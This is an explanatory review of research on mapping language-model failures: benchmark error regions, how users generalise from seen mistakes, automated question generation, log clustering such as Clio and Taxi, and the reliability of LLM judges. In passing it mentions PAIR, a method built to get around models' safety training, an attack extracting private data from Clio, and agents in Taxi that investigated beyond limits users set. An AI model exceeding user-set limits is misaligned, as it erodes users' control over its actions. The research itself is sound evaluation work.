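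Running the search again on MMLU may not give useful rules for a much stronger model. If a model disagreed with the answer key on only 6% of the questions, much of that disagreement could come from faulty questions, which make up about the same share of the benchmark. The search might then single out virology, where faulty questions are especially common. Researchers would need harder questions with more reliable answers, and harder questions may be even less like the ones people ask.

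Tools can make a rule unnecessary without any change to the model. The advice not to rely on GPT-3.5-turbo for global statistics came from a test in which the model answered from memory. OpenAI's guide for ChatGPT users lists web search among the assistant's sources. An assistant that looks up a literacy rate doesn't have to remember it, though it may pick an outdated source or misread a table. Similarly, a model with a calculator doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself, provided that it recognises when to use the calculator and enters the right numbers.

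If an assistant uses a tool only some of the time, part of the old weakness remains. Suppose a model is wrong on 58% of statistics questions when it answers from memory and 5% when it searches, and it searches nine times out of ten. Its overall error rate is about 10%, so the old rule no longer meets the cutoff. But the answers it gives without searching are still wrong 58% of the time, and users who have dropped the rule will trust them. A better rule would be "check a global statistic if the assistant did not search for it". Users can follow it if the interface shows when a search took place.

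This kind of rule describes how the assistant produced an answer, so the user can apply it only after asking. The methods for finding error regions on MMLU could not have discovered it, because the model had no tools in those tests. To find such rules, researchers would have to test the assistant with its tools switched on and repeat the test whenever the company changed the tools.

### Rules about operations

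The case for transfer is strongest for rules about specific tasks, such as multiplying long numbers, counting items or recalling an exact figure. Many kinds of request can involve multiplication, such as planning a budget, scaling a recipe or comparing phone contracts, and there is no obvious reason to expect a model that multiplies badly on a test to do better on these. The classifier behind OpenAI's data would probably file them under practical guidance or seeking information, so the 4.6% for programming, mathematics and data analysis understates how often a rule about multiplication could apply.

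A rule about a topic may reveal little about what causes the errors. GPT-3.5-turbo may have done poorly on Global Facts because the questions were about poverty and life expectancy, or because they required it to recall exact figures. If the second explanation is right, the rule "do not rely on the model for exact figures from memory" would also protect users who ask about sports records or a town's population. The topic rule would miss those requests and would needlessly discourage users from asking why literacy rates rise.

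Of the two datasets that Stringham and colleagues used, MMLU labels questions by school subject, while MathCAMPS labels them by skill, such as adding fractions, which is much closer to an operation. The MathCAMPS rules are therefore better candidates for transfer to chat requests, although they cover only school mathematics. A researcher could test this by putting the same fraction sums into recipes and budgets and comparing the error rates, but neither of the MMLU studies did so.

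A rule learned from a benchmark may not hold for requests to a chat assistant. A model can succeed at one task and fail at another that seems to require the same operation. Vafa and colleagues give the example of Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, which worked out an economic quantity correctly but got a sum with nested brackets wrong, so "arithmetic" would be too broad a name for its weakness. Rewording a question can also change a model's answer, so a rule may fail on a request that differs from the benchmark only in its phrasing. Users also have to notice that a request involves the operation, which is harder when it is one step in planning a holiday than when it is the whole question.

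Rules about operations may also become outdated sooner. A single underlying cause lets such a rule apply to many requests, but it also makes the weakness easier for developers to fix. For example, a calculator can remove a weakness in multiplication from every topic, whereas no single tool would make a model good at moral scenarios.

### How people generalise from the answers they see

No short list of rules covers most of what people ask, so users have to judge the remaining requests themselves, largely by generalising from answers they have already seen. Vafa and colleagues studied this kind of generalising in 2024 with questions from MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks chosen to be difficult for language models. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate.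 The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A right answer about a television sitcom, for example, should tell them nothing about arithmetic. The researchers therefore focused on pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when this would happen. It predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. People thus seem to learn more from failures than from successes, which suggests that showing failures is an efficient way to teach.

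Vafa and colleagues then measured how well people's expectations matched the results of eight models. If b is the probability a person gives to the model answering correctly, the score for a question is b when the model is right and α × (1 − b) when it is wrong. The weight α sets how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to doubt a right one. The researchers divided the total by the highest possible score, so a perfect match gives 1.

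When both mistakes counted equally, GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models, 0.569. When trusting a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, it had the lowest, 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when the stakes are high. The gap is small, though, since the best model at that weight, Alpaca 7B, scored only 0.392. At that weight, the score depends almost entirely on the questions the model got wrong. Judging by the scores, people would have given those answers a little over a 60% chance of being right, whichever model they came from. These expectations also came from BERT's imitation of people, tested on 500 pairs of questions. The stronger finding may be that a short interaction left people overconfident about every model's wrong answers.

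Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, find that these misjudgments arise partly because people expect a model to do worse on problems that humans find difficult. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, but its results did not correlate with how hard people found each problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on the harder problems, though their estimates fell with difficulty about half as steeply as when predicting a person's results.

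The habit persisted with practice. In a second experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or to the AI, and saw each time whether their choice had succeeded. The AI got 66% of both blue and green problems right, while humans got 78% of the blue ones right and 23% of the green ones. The best policy was to use humans for blue and the AI for green, which gives 72% overall, compared with 66% for using the AI for everything. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers as a chatbot does, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything, compared with 15% when it was presented as a neutral "black box". A failure rule for this AI would be a single line, "use a human for blue problems", but many people did not work it out from 60 examples.

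*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) notes that people tend to decide that a language model either can or cannot do something. Such a user could broaden a rule about global statistics into "it gets facts wrong" and apply it to requests for which nobody has tested it. Participants in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* had already formed their own rules from using ChatGPT. One thought it was better at logical or factual questions than at analysing society, and another thought it usually went wrong on programming tasks that needed creativity.

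Dreyfuss and Raux also tested how people react to mistakes on real requests, using Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They picked pairs of useless answers to the same question, one a more understandable misreading than the other. For a question about which car seat to buy, an understandable mistake would be advice on where to install the seat, and a strange one would be advice on baby food. Of the participants who saw strange mistakes, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw understandable ones. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so some parents probably gave up a good source of advice because its few mistakes seemed strange.

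In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw an AI tool draw ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then said how much they would pay to use the tool for a task that would earn them $0.50 if it succeeded. They bid slightly less after seeing errors on easy diagrams ($0.23) than on hard ones ($0.25), but the difference was not statistically significant.

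More errors lowered the bids, from $0.27 after one error to $0.21 after five. A participant who expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid up to $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five. The bids therefore fell much less than the results justified, although participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves and may have doubted their ability to do so.

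Anthis and colleagues suggest that people's reactions to a tool depend both on whether it fails where they expect and on how clearly they can see where it fails. People readily use a calculator, though it is nothing like a person, because they know what it can do. In this experiment, the errors followed a simple pattern that was equally easy to notice in both groups, and they propose varying how easy the pattern is to learn. If they are right, a failure rule could help people use a model with strange weaknesses, as long as the rule describes a pattern that also appears in their own requests.

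## Looking for error regions in open-ended use

Fixed benchmarks limit which errors a search can find, so some researchers work without them. They have a language model write new test questions aimed at one model's weaknesses, or they look for failures in conversations people have had with an assistant. The new questions can come with answers that a computer can check, but users may never ask anything like them. Real conversations avoid that problem but have no answer key.

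### Writing new questions

*ProbeLLM*, from February 2026, starts with questions from existing benchmarks and collects some that the tested model gets wrong. A second language model, GPT-5.2 in the main experiments, then writes further questions based on them. To find new weaknesses, a "Macro" step gives the second model a sample of the questions tried so far and asks for one on a different topic. To check whether a mistake recurs, a "Micro" step has it change a detail of one question, such as a name, and keep the topic.

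Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs, decides which question to build on next. Each question is a point in a tree, and the questions written from it are its branches. For each point, the method counts the attempts made from there, N, and how many of them the model got wrong, E. From a point u, it moves to the branch v with the highest value of

E(v) / N(v) + β × √( ln N(u) / N(v) )

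The first term favours branches that often lead to failures, the second favours branches with few attempts, and β sets the balance between them. Suppose N(u) is 20 and β is 0.5. A branch with 6 failures in 10 attempts scores 0.60 + 0.27 = 0.87, and one with 1 failure in 2 attempts scores 0.50 + 0.61 = 1.11. The search tries the second branch next, although its observed failure rate is lower, because two attempts are too few to estimate that rate well. The search uses the same formula to choose between Macro and Micro steps.

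The writer can search the web and run Python code to work out the right answer. GPT-5.2 then compares the tested model's answer with it. The researchers allow only questions with a definite answer, to keep the comparison reliable, and leave open-ended requests to future work. The method therefore goes beyond a fixed set of questions, though its questions are still like those in benchmarks.

Five people with a computer science background checked a sample. They agreed with all of GPT-5.2's comparisons and judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct. The other 6.4% could greatly inflate a strong model's measured error rate. When GPT-5.2 was itself tested, it was marked wrong on 29% of the questions. If the sample is typical and GPT-5.2 was right wherever the reference answer was faulty, more than a fifth of the answers marked wrong were correct.

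**Grouping and describing the failures.** Embedding the questions alone tends to group them by subject. To avoid this, GPT-5.2 describes how each wrong answer differs from the right one, and an embedding model turns the question and this description into one list of numbers. Questions on different subjects can then lie closer together if the tested model made the same kind of mistake on them. HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, groups failures that lie densely together and leaves out isolated ones. It doesn't need the number of groups in advance.

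A language model then writes a description of each group. Its prompt contains a few typical failures and several from the edge of the group, each paired with the most similar question that the model being tested got right. These pairs show where the weakness stops. For groups below a certain size, the prompt contains only the failures.

The table compares the groups of failures that the researchers obtained from existing benchmarks with those from ProbeLLM's questions.

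| Model tested | Groups, benchmarks | Average size | Groups, ProbeLLM | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 30 | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 60 | 19 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114 | 11 | 14 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 25 | 18 | 11 |

When the researchers clustered the failures from both sources together, few groups contained failures from both, so ProbeLLM did find new kinds of failures. But it has more groups partly because its failures divide more finely. For Llama, each source produced about 240 grouped failures, which formed 19 groups for ProbeLLM and 4 for the other source. The Micro steps probably also create some of the groups, because a dozen variants of one failed question will lie close together in any embedding.

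ProbeLLM also provoked errors at a higher rate than two earlier methods. Llama 3.1 8B got between 71% and 90% of ProbeLLM's questions wrong, depending on the starting benchmark. The range was 38% to 67% for AutoDetect, a 2024 method that looks for weak topics and writes harder questions about them, and 35% to 46% for PAIR, which was built to get around models' safety training. The researchers compared the three methods only on Llama. Clustering left out 37% of ProbeLLM's failures on Llama as isolated, compared with 61% for AutoDetect and 77% for PAIR. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it left out half of ProbeLLM's failures.

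In a comparison of model generations, the number of groups fell from 16 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 5 for GPT-5.2. One of the remaining weaknesses concerned hyperfine splitting, a detail of a specialised kind of spectroscopy that few users will ever ask about. The count also depends on the source of the questions. GPT-5.2 had 10 groups when either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Llama 3.3 70B wrote the questions.

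The researchers intend the descriptions for debugging and monitoring, so the readers are developers. Each test case costs less than $0.10, so a 500-question search costs under $50 and is easy to repeat for every new model. But each repeat produces different questions, so developers can't tell whether an old weakness is gone unless they also keep the old questions.

### How often users would meet these failures

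An adversarial search shows that a failure exists, but not how often it occurs, because the search keeps returning to areas where the model fails. GPT-3.5-turbo got 31% of MMLU questions wrong in the 2023 study. On the questions that ProbeLLM developed from MMLU, GPT-3.5-turbo got 76% wrong.

Suppose a model errs on 80% of questions about one narrow topic and on 20% of everything else. A search that spends 90% of its attempts on the narrow topic will find an error rate of 74%. If the topic makes up 1% of users' requests, the model errs on 20.6% of all their requests, and a warning about the topic would cover only about 4% of those errors.

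Differences between models are equally hard to interpret. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) describes an adaptive search for claims by meeting assistants that the meeting doesn't support. The search produced 1,049 findings for three models. Invented or over-specific action items made up 15.8% of the findings for GPT-5.2-chat and 8.3% of those for GPT-4.1. These percentages are shares of each model's findings, so they don't show which model invents more action items. If the search had found 200 problems with GPT-5.2-chat and 400 with GPT-4.1, the same percentages would mean about 32 cases for GPT-5.2-chat and 33 for GPT-4.1.

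Such findings could still help users, because some concern features users can see in the answer. Someone reading a meeting summary can see an action item without knowing whether anyone agreed to it, so "Check action items against the recording" is a usable rule if invented action items are common enough to justify the effort. To find out how common they are, a researcher would have to check the action items in an ordinary sample of summaries.

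### Errors in conversation

A chatbot's reply can be bad without being false. Petrak, Tran and Gurevych (2025), in *Towards Automated Error Discovery*, count any undesirable behaviour in a reply as an error, including contradictions and failures of social competence. Their datasets label replies that ignore a request, miss a detail the user gave or are offensive. New types of error can appear when a company updates its model or users' behaviour changes, so the researchers built a system called SEEED that can also recognise previously unknown types.

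1. Llama 3.1 8B summarises the conversation, concentrating on signs of an error in the last reply.
2. Two small language models turn the conversation and the summary into embeddings, and SEEED combines them into one.
3. Training on the known types moves conversations with the same type of error closer together and pushes the others apart.
4. A clustering algorithm assigns new conversations to types. It lets a conversation belong partly to several clusters, which suits errors that resemble each other.
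5. If a cluster matches no known type, Llama reads some of its conversations and writes a definition.

To test this, Petrak and colleagues withheld some error types during training. The table shows how often each system correctly identified the withheld types when they made up half of all types.

| Dataset | Random guess | GPT-4o | SEEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEDI-Error (generated conversations about tasks) | 10% | 17% | 22% |
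| Soda-Eval (generated everyday conversations) | 10% | 19% | 30% |
| ABCEval (people talking with chatbots) | 6% | 42% | 62% |

GPT-4o did worse even though its prompt defined all the types, including the withheld ones. On ABCEval, a method adapted from research on users' intentions scored 64%, slightly higher than SEEED. The generated definitions were mostly close to the originals, but the one for antisocial replies covered only offensive language, not unsafe behaviour.

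SEEED can't supply an error rate because its experiments assume that the last reply always contains an error, so the system only sorts errors and doesn't detect them. The researchers also had to give the clustering step the total number of error types. The definitions describe replies, so a user couldn't apply them when deciding whether to ask.

The model itself can use such descriptions. In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) had pairs of GPT-4o agents solve puzzles in which each agent had different information or tools. GPT-4o then read the 400 conversations and described 1,621 mistakes in general terms, such as repeating a failed approach without changing it. Clustering sorted these into six types. Six was a design choice, since the procedure makes three groups and splits each in two.

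The researchers wrote one instruction for each type and added all six to the agents' prompts. Success rose from 60.5% to 70.5% in 200 new conversations. Success meant solving the puzzle, so the gain doesn't depend on GPT-4o's opinion. But the comparison agents had no extra instructions, so general advice to be careful might have produced part of the gain. Where this works, a company could fix a weakness without teaching users anything.

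### Searching the logs

A company that runs an assistant has records of what people ask it, but they contain private information and there are too many to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system Anthropic built to analyse conversations with Claude. A language model extracts features of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done. The system embeds the task descriptions, groups them with k-means, and has a language model name each group and arrange the groups in a hierarchy.

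To protect privacy, Clio instructs the models that write the summaries to leave out identifying details, drops groups that come from too few people or conversations, and uses another model to remove any group whose summary still contains private information. These measures reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) presents an attack that extracts private information from Clio's output.

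On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% into the right category. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a sample of a million conversations, web and mobile app development was the largest category, with over 10%. Clio's groups are nearly enough for writing failure rules, because they describe requests rather than replies, and their sizes show how often each kind of request comes up. But they don't show whether Claude's replies were good. An analyst can colour the map by the share of refusals in each group, and could do the same with errors if each conversation had an error label.

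Researchers get such labels in several ways. For *OBLIQ-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4-nano read real chatbot conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and flagged those in which the assistant dropped part of an instruction, broke a requested format or changed something without reason. Keyword searches can't find these failures because no particular words mark them.

Users can also report failures. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) sorts 621 complaints about voice assistants into 25 categories. The most common was failure to carry out the task (23.7%), followed by stilted conversation (18.8%). A search based on right and wrong answers would miss stilted conversation. Like the findings about meeting assistants, these figures are shares of complaints, not rates of failure.

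*MonitrLLM* (2026) reports failures in 45 (23.1%) of 194 conversations that users rated and annotated. With so few conversations, the true rate for similar ones could be from about 17% to 29%, and dividing the 45 failures among kinds of request would leave too few in each to establish an error region. Conversations with a failure had an average rating of 3.02, against 4.54 for the others, partly because a low rating could itself count as a failure.

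Reviewers could recognise most of the failures only by reading the conversation together with the user's note about what had happened. A reply can look fine to an outsider and still be useless to the person who asked, for example because it rests on claims they can't check. Neither language models nor human reviewers can reliably notice this from the conversation alone.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks by using tools, leave even longer records. Dar (2026), in *Taxi*, describes a system that the security company Rival built for its engineers. It clusters the individual steps of each run instead of whole runs, and can also sort steps by text patterns. The report lists five problems that engineers found because similar steps had ended up in one cluster:

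- a search tool that reported no matches for valid patterns
- agents that investigated things outside the limits the user had set
- agents that looked up the same unchanging fact on every run
- a missing program that agents kept trying to use
- an expired password-like credential that caused failures across many runs

Many of these runs still completed their task, so labeling them as successes or failures would not have revealed the problem. Dar calls the cases anecdotal and gives no rates. Engineers would need to fix most of the problems, and only the second would make a useful warning for users, such as "check what the agent has accessed".

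Taxi came closer to a failure rule on a benchmark with known answers. Four agents, running on DeepSeek R1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, judged whether 2,737 security warnings about computer code were genuine. Each agent was right only about a quarter of the time on warnings about web page code and network security, and almost always right about third-party code and code not in live use. These figures leave out one code collection that seemed to have faulty labels. A programmer can see what a warning is about before asking an agent, so they could follow a rule such as "do not rely on these agents for warnings about web page code". The rule also comes with an error rate for each of the four models.

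### When a language model decides what failed

When there is no answer key, error labels usually come from an LLM judge, a language model that scores another system's output. The search then finds regions where the judge gives replies low scores, which may differ from the regions where the replies are bad.

The two can differ even when the judge has official answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge and human reviewers marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions.

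| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

People and the judge agreed on 88.3% of the answers, but people rejected 28.0% and the judge 37.9%, partly because the judge was stricter about answers that were right but not specific enough. The ratio of wrong to right answers is 0.39 by the human count and 0.61 by the judge's. With a cutoff of 0.5, the answers would form an error region by the judge's count but not by the human count.

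A strict judge distorts the search for error regions more when the model is good. This one rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted (10.8 out of 72.0) and caught 97% of the bad ones. If it behaved the same way with a model that is wrong only 5% of the time, it would reject 19% of all answers, and only a quarter of those rejections would be real errors. A search through them would mostly find the kinds of good answers that the judge wrongly rejects.

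Judges agree with people better on some tasks than on others:

- In *NC-Bench* (2026), two judges each agreed with a person on 95% of 60 replies. The task was narrow, such as deciding whether an assistant had repeated itself when asked to. Kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was about 0.90.
- In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), one of the researchers agreed with the judge on the quality of replies in 74 of 80 comparisons.
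- In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), GPT-4o's scores followed human ratings most closely on empathy and respectful tone. They were less dependable on fine ethical distinctions, on which people also agreed less with each other.
- In *ES-MemEval* (2026), which tests chatbots for emotional support, kappa was above 0.6 for question answering and summaries. For dialogue, it was 0.57 for one version of a chatbot and 0.19 for another.

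The judge and people gave the same score in 86.7% of cases for the version with a kappa of 0.19. Agreement was high despite the low kappa because people gave nearly all of that version's replies high marks, so a judge that praised everything would also have agreed with them most of the time. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence that a judge can find rare failures, and someone searching for error regions needs to know how many of the bad replies the judge catches.

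Judges also make many of the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares LLM judges with decision models, which choose among fixed answers without writing text. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by doctors, one decision model gave 92 wrong verdicts. Three LLM judges repeated 55.8% of these, about twice the 27.5% expected if their mistakes were independent. Taking the middle verdict of three LLM judges didn't help much either. It matched another decision model's wrong answer in 73 of the 84 cases where that model was confidently wrong. Some of these shared mistakes may really be errors in the human labels.

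The background review in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) adds that judges tend to favour text they wrote themselves, and that a judge can give very consistent scores that hardly match people's. If a judge shares the tested model's blind spots, it will approve the confident mistakes that users also accept, and the search will miss the error regions users most need to know about.

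### From logs to rules for users

A company could correct for a judge's strictness without labelling every conversation by hand. Let t be the true share of bad replies in a group, d the share of bad replies that the judge catches and f the share of good replies that it wrongly rejects. The share that it rejects overall is

q = t × d + (1 − t) × f

so t = (q − f) / (d − f). With the figures from the legal questions (d = 0.97 and f = 0.15), a group in which the judge rejects 25% of replies has a true error rate of about 12%. But if the judge wrongly rejects only 5% of good replies in that group, the true rate is about 22%. Since judges do better on some kinds of task than on others, people would have to check a sample of replies from each group, and for requests that depend on the user's situation they would also need to hear from the user.

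Combined with groups like Clio's, this would give users a table showing how common each kind of request is and how often the assistant gets it wrong. Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic report which tasks people bring to Claude, but not how well Claude does on each. The privacy filter would keep rare kinds of request out, so the table would suit rules about common requests better than warnings about unusual ones.

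The table would also need updating with every new model. Taxi has a mechanism for this, although Dar designed it for engineers. Once a team understands a problem, it writes a check that fails if the problem reappears in new runs. The team can attach past failures to the check, and if the check no longer detects them, Taxi reports an error in the check itself. If no new run is relevant, Taxi reports the check as skipped rather than passed. A rule for users would need the same distinction, because a weakness nobody has retested on the new model may still be there.
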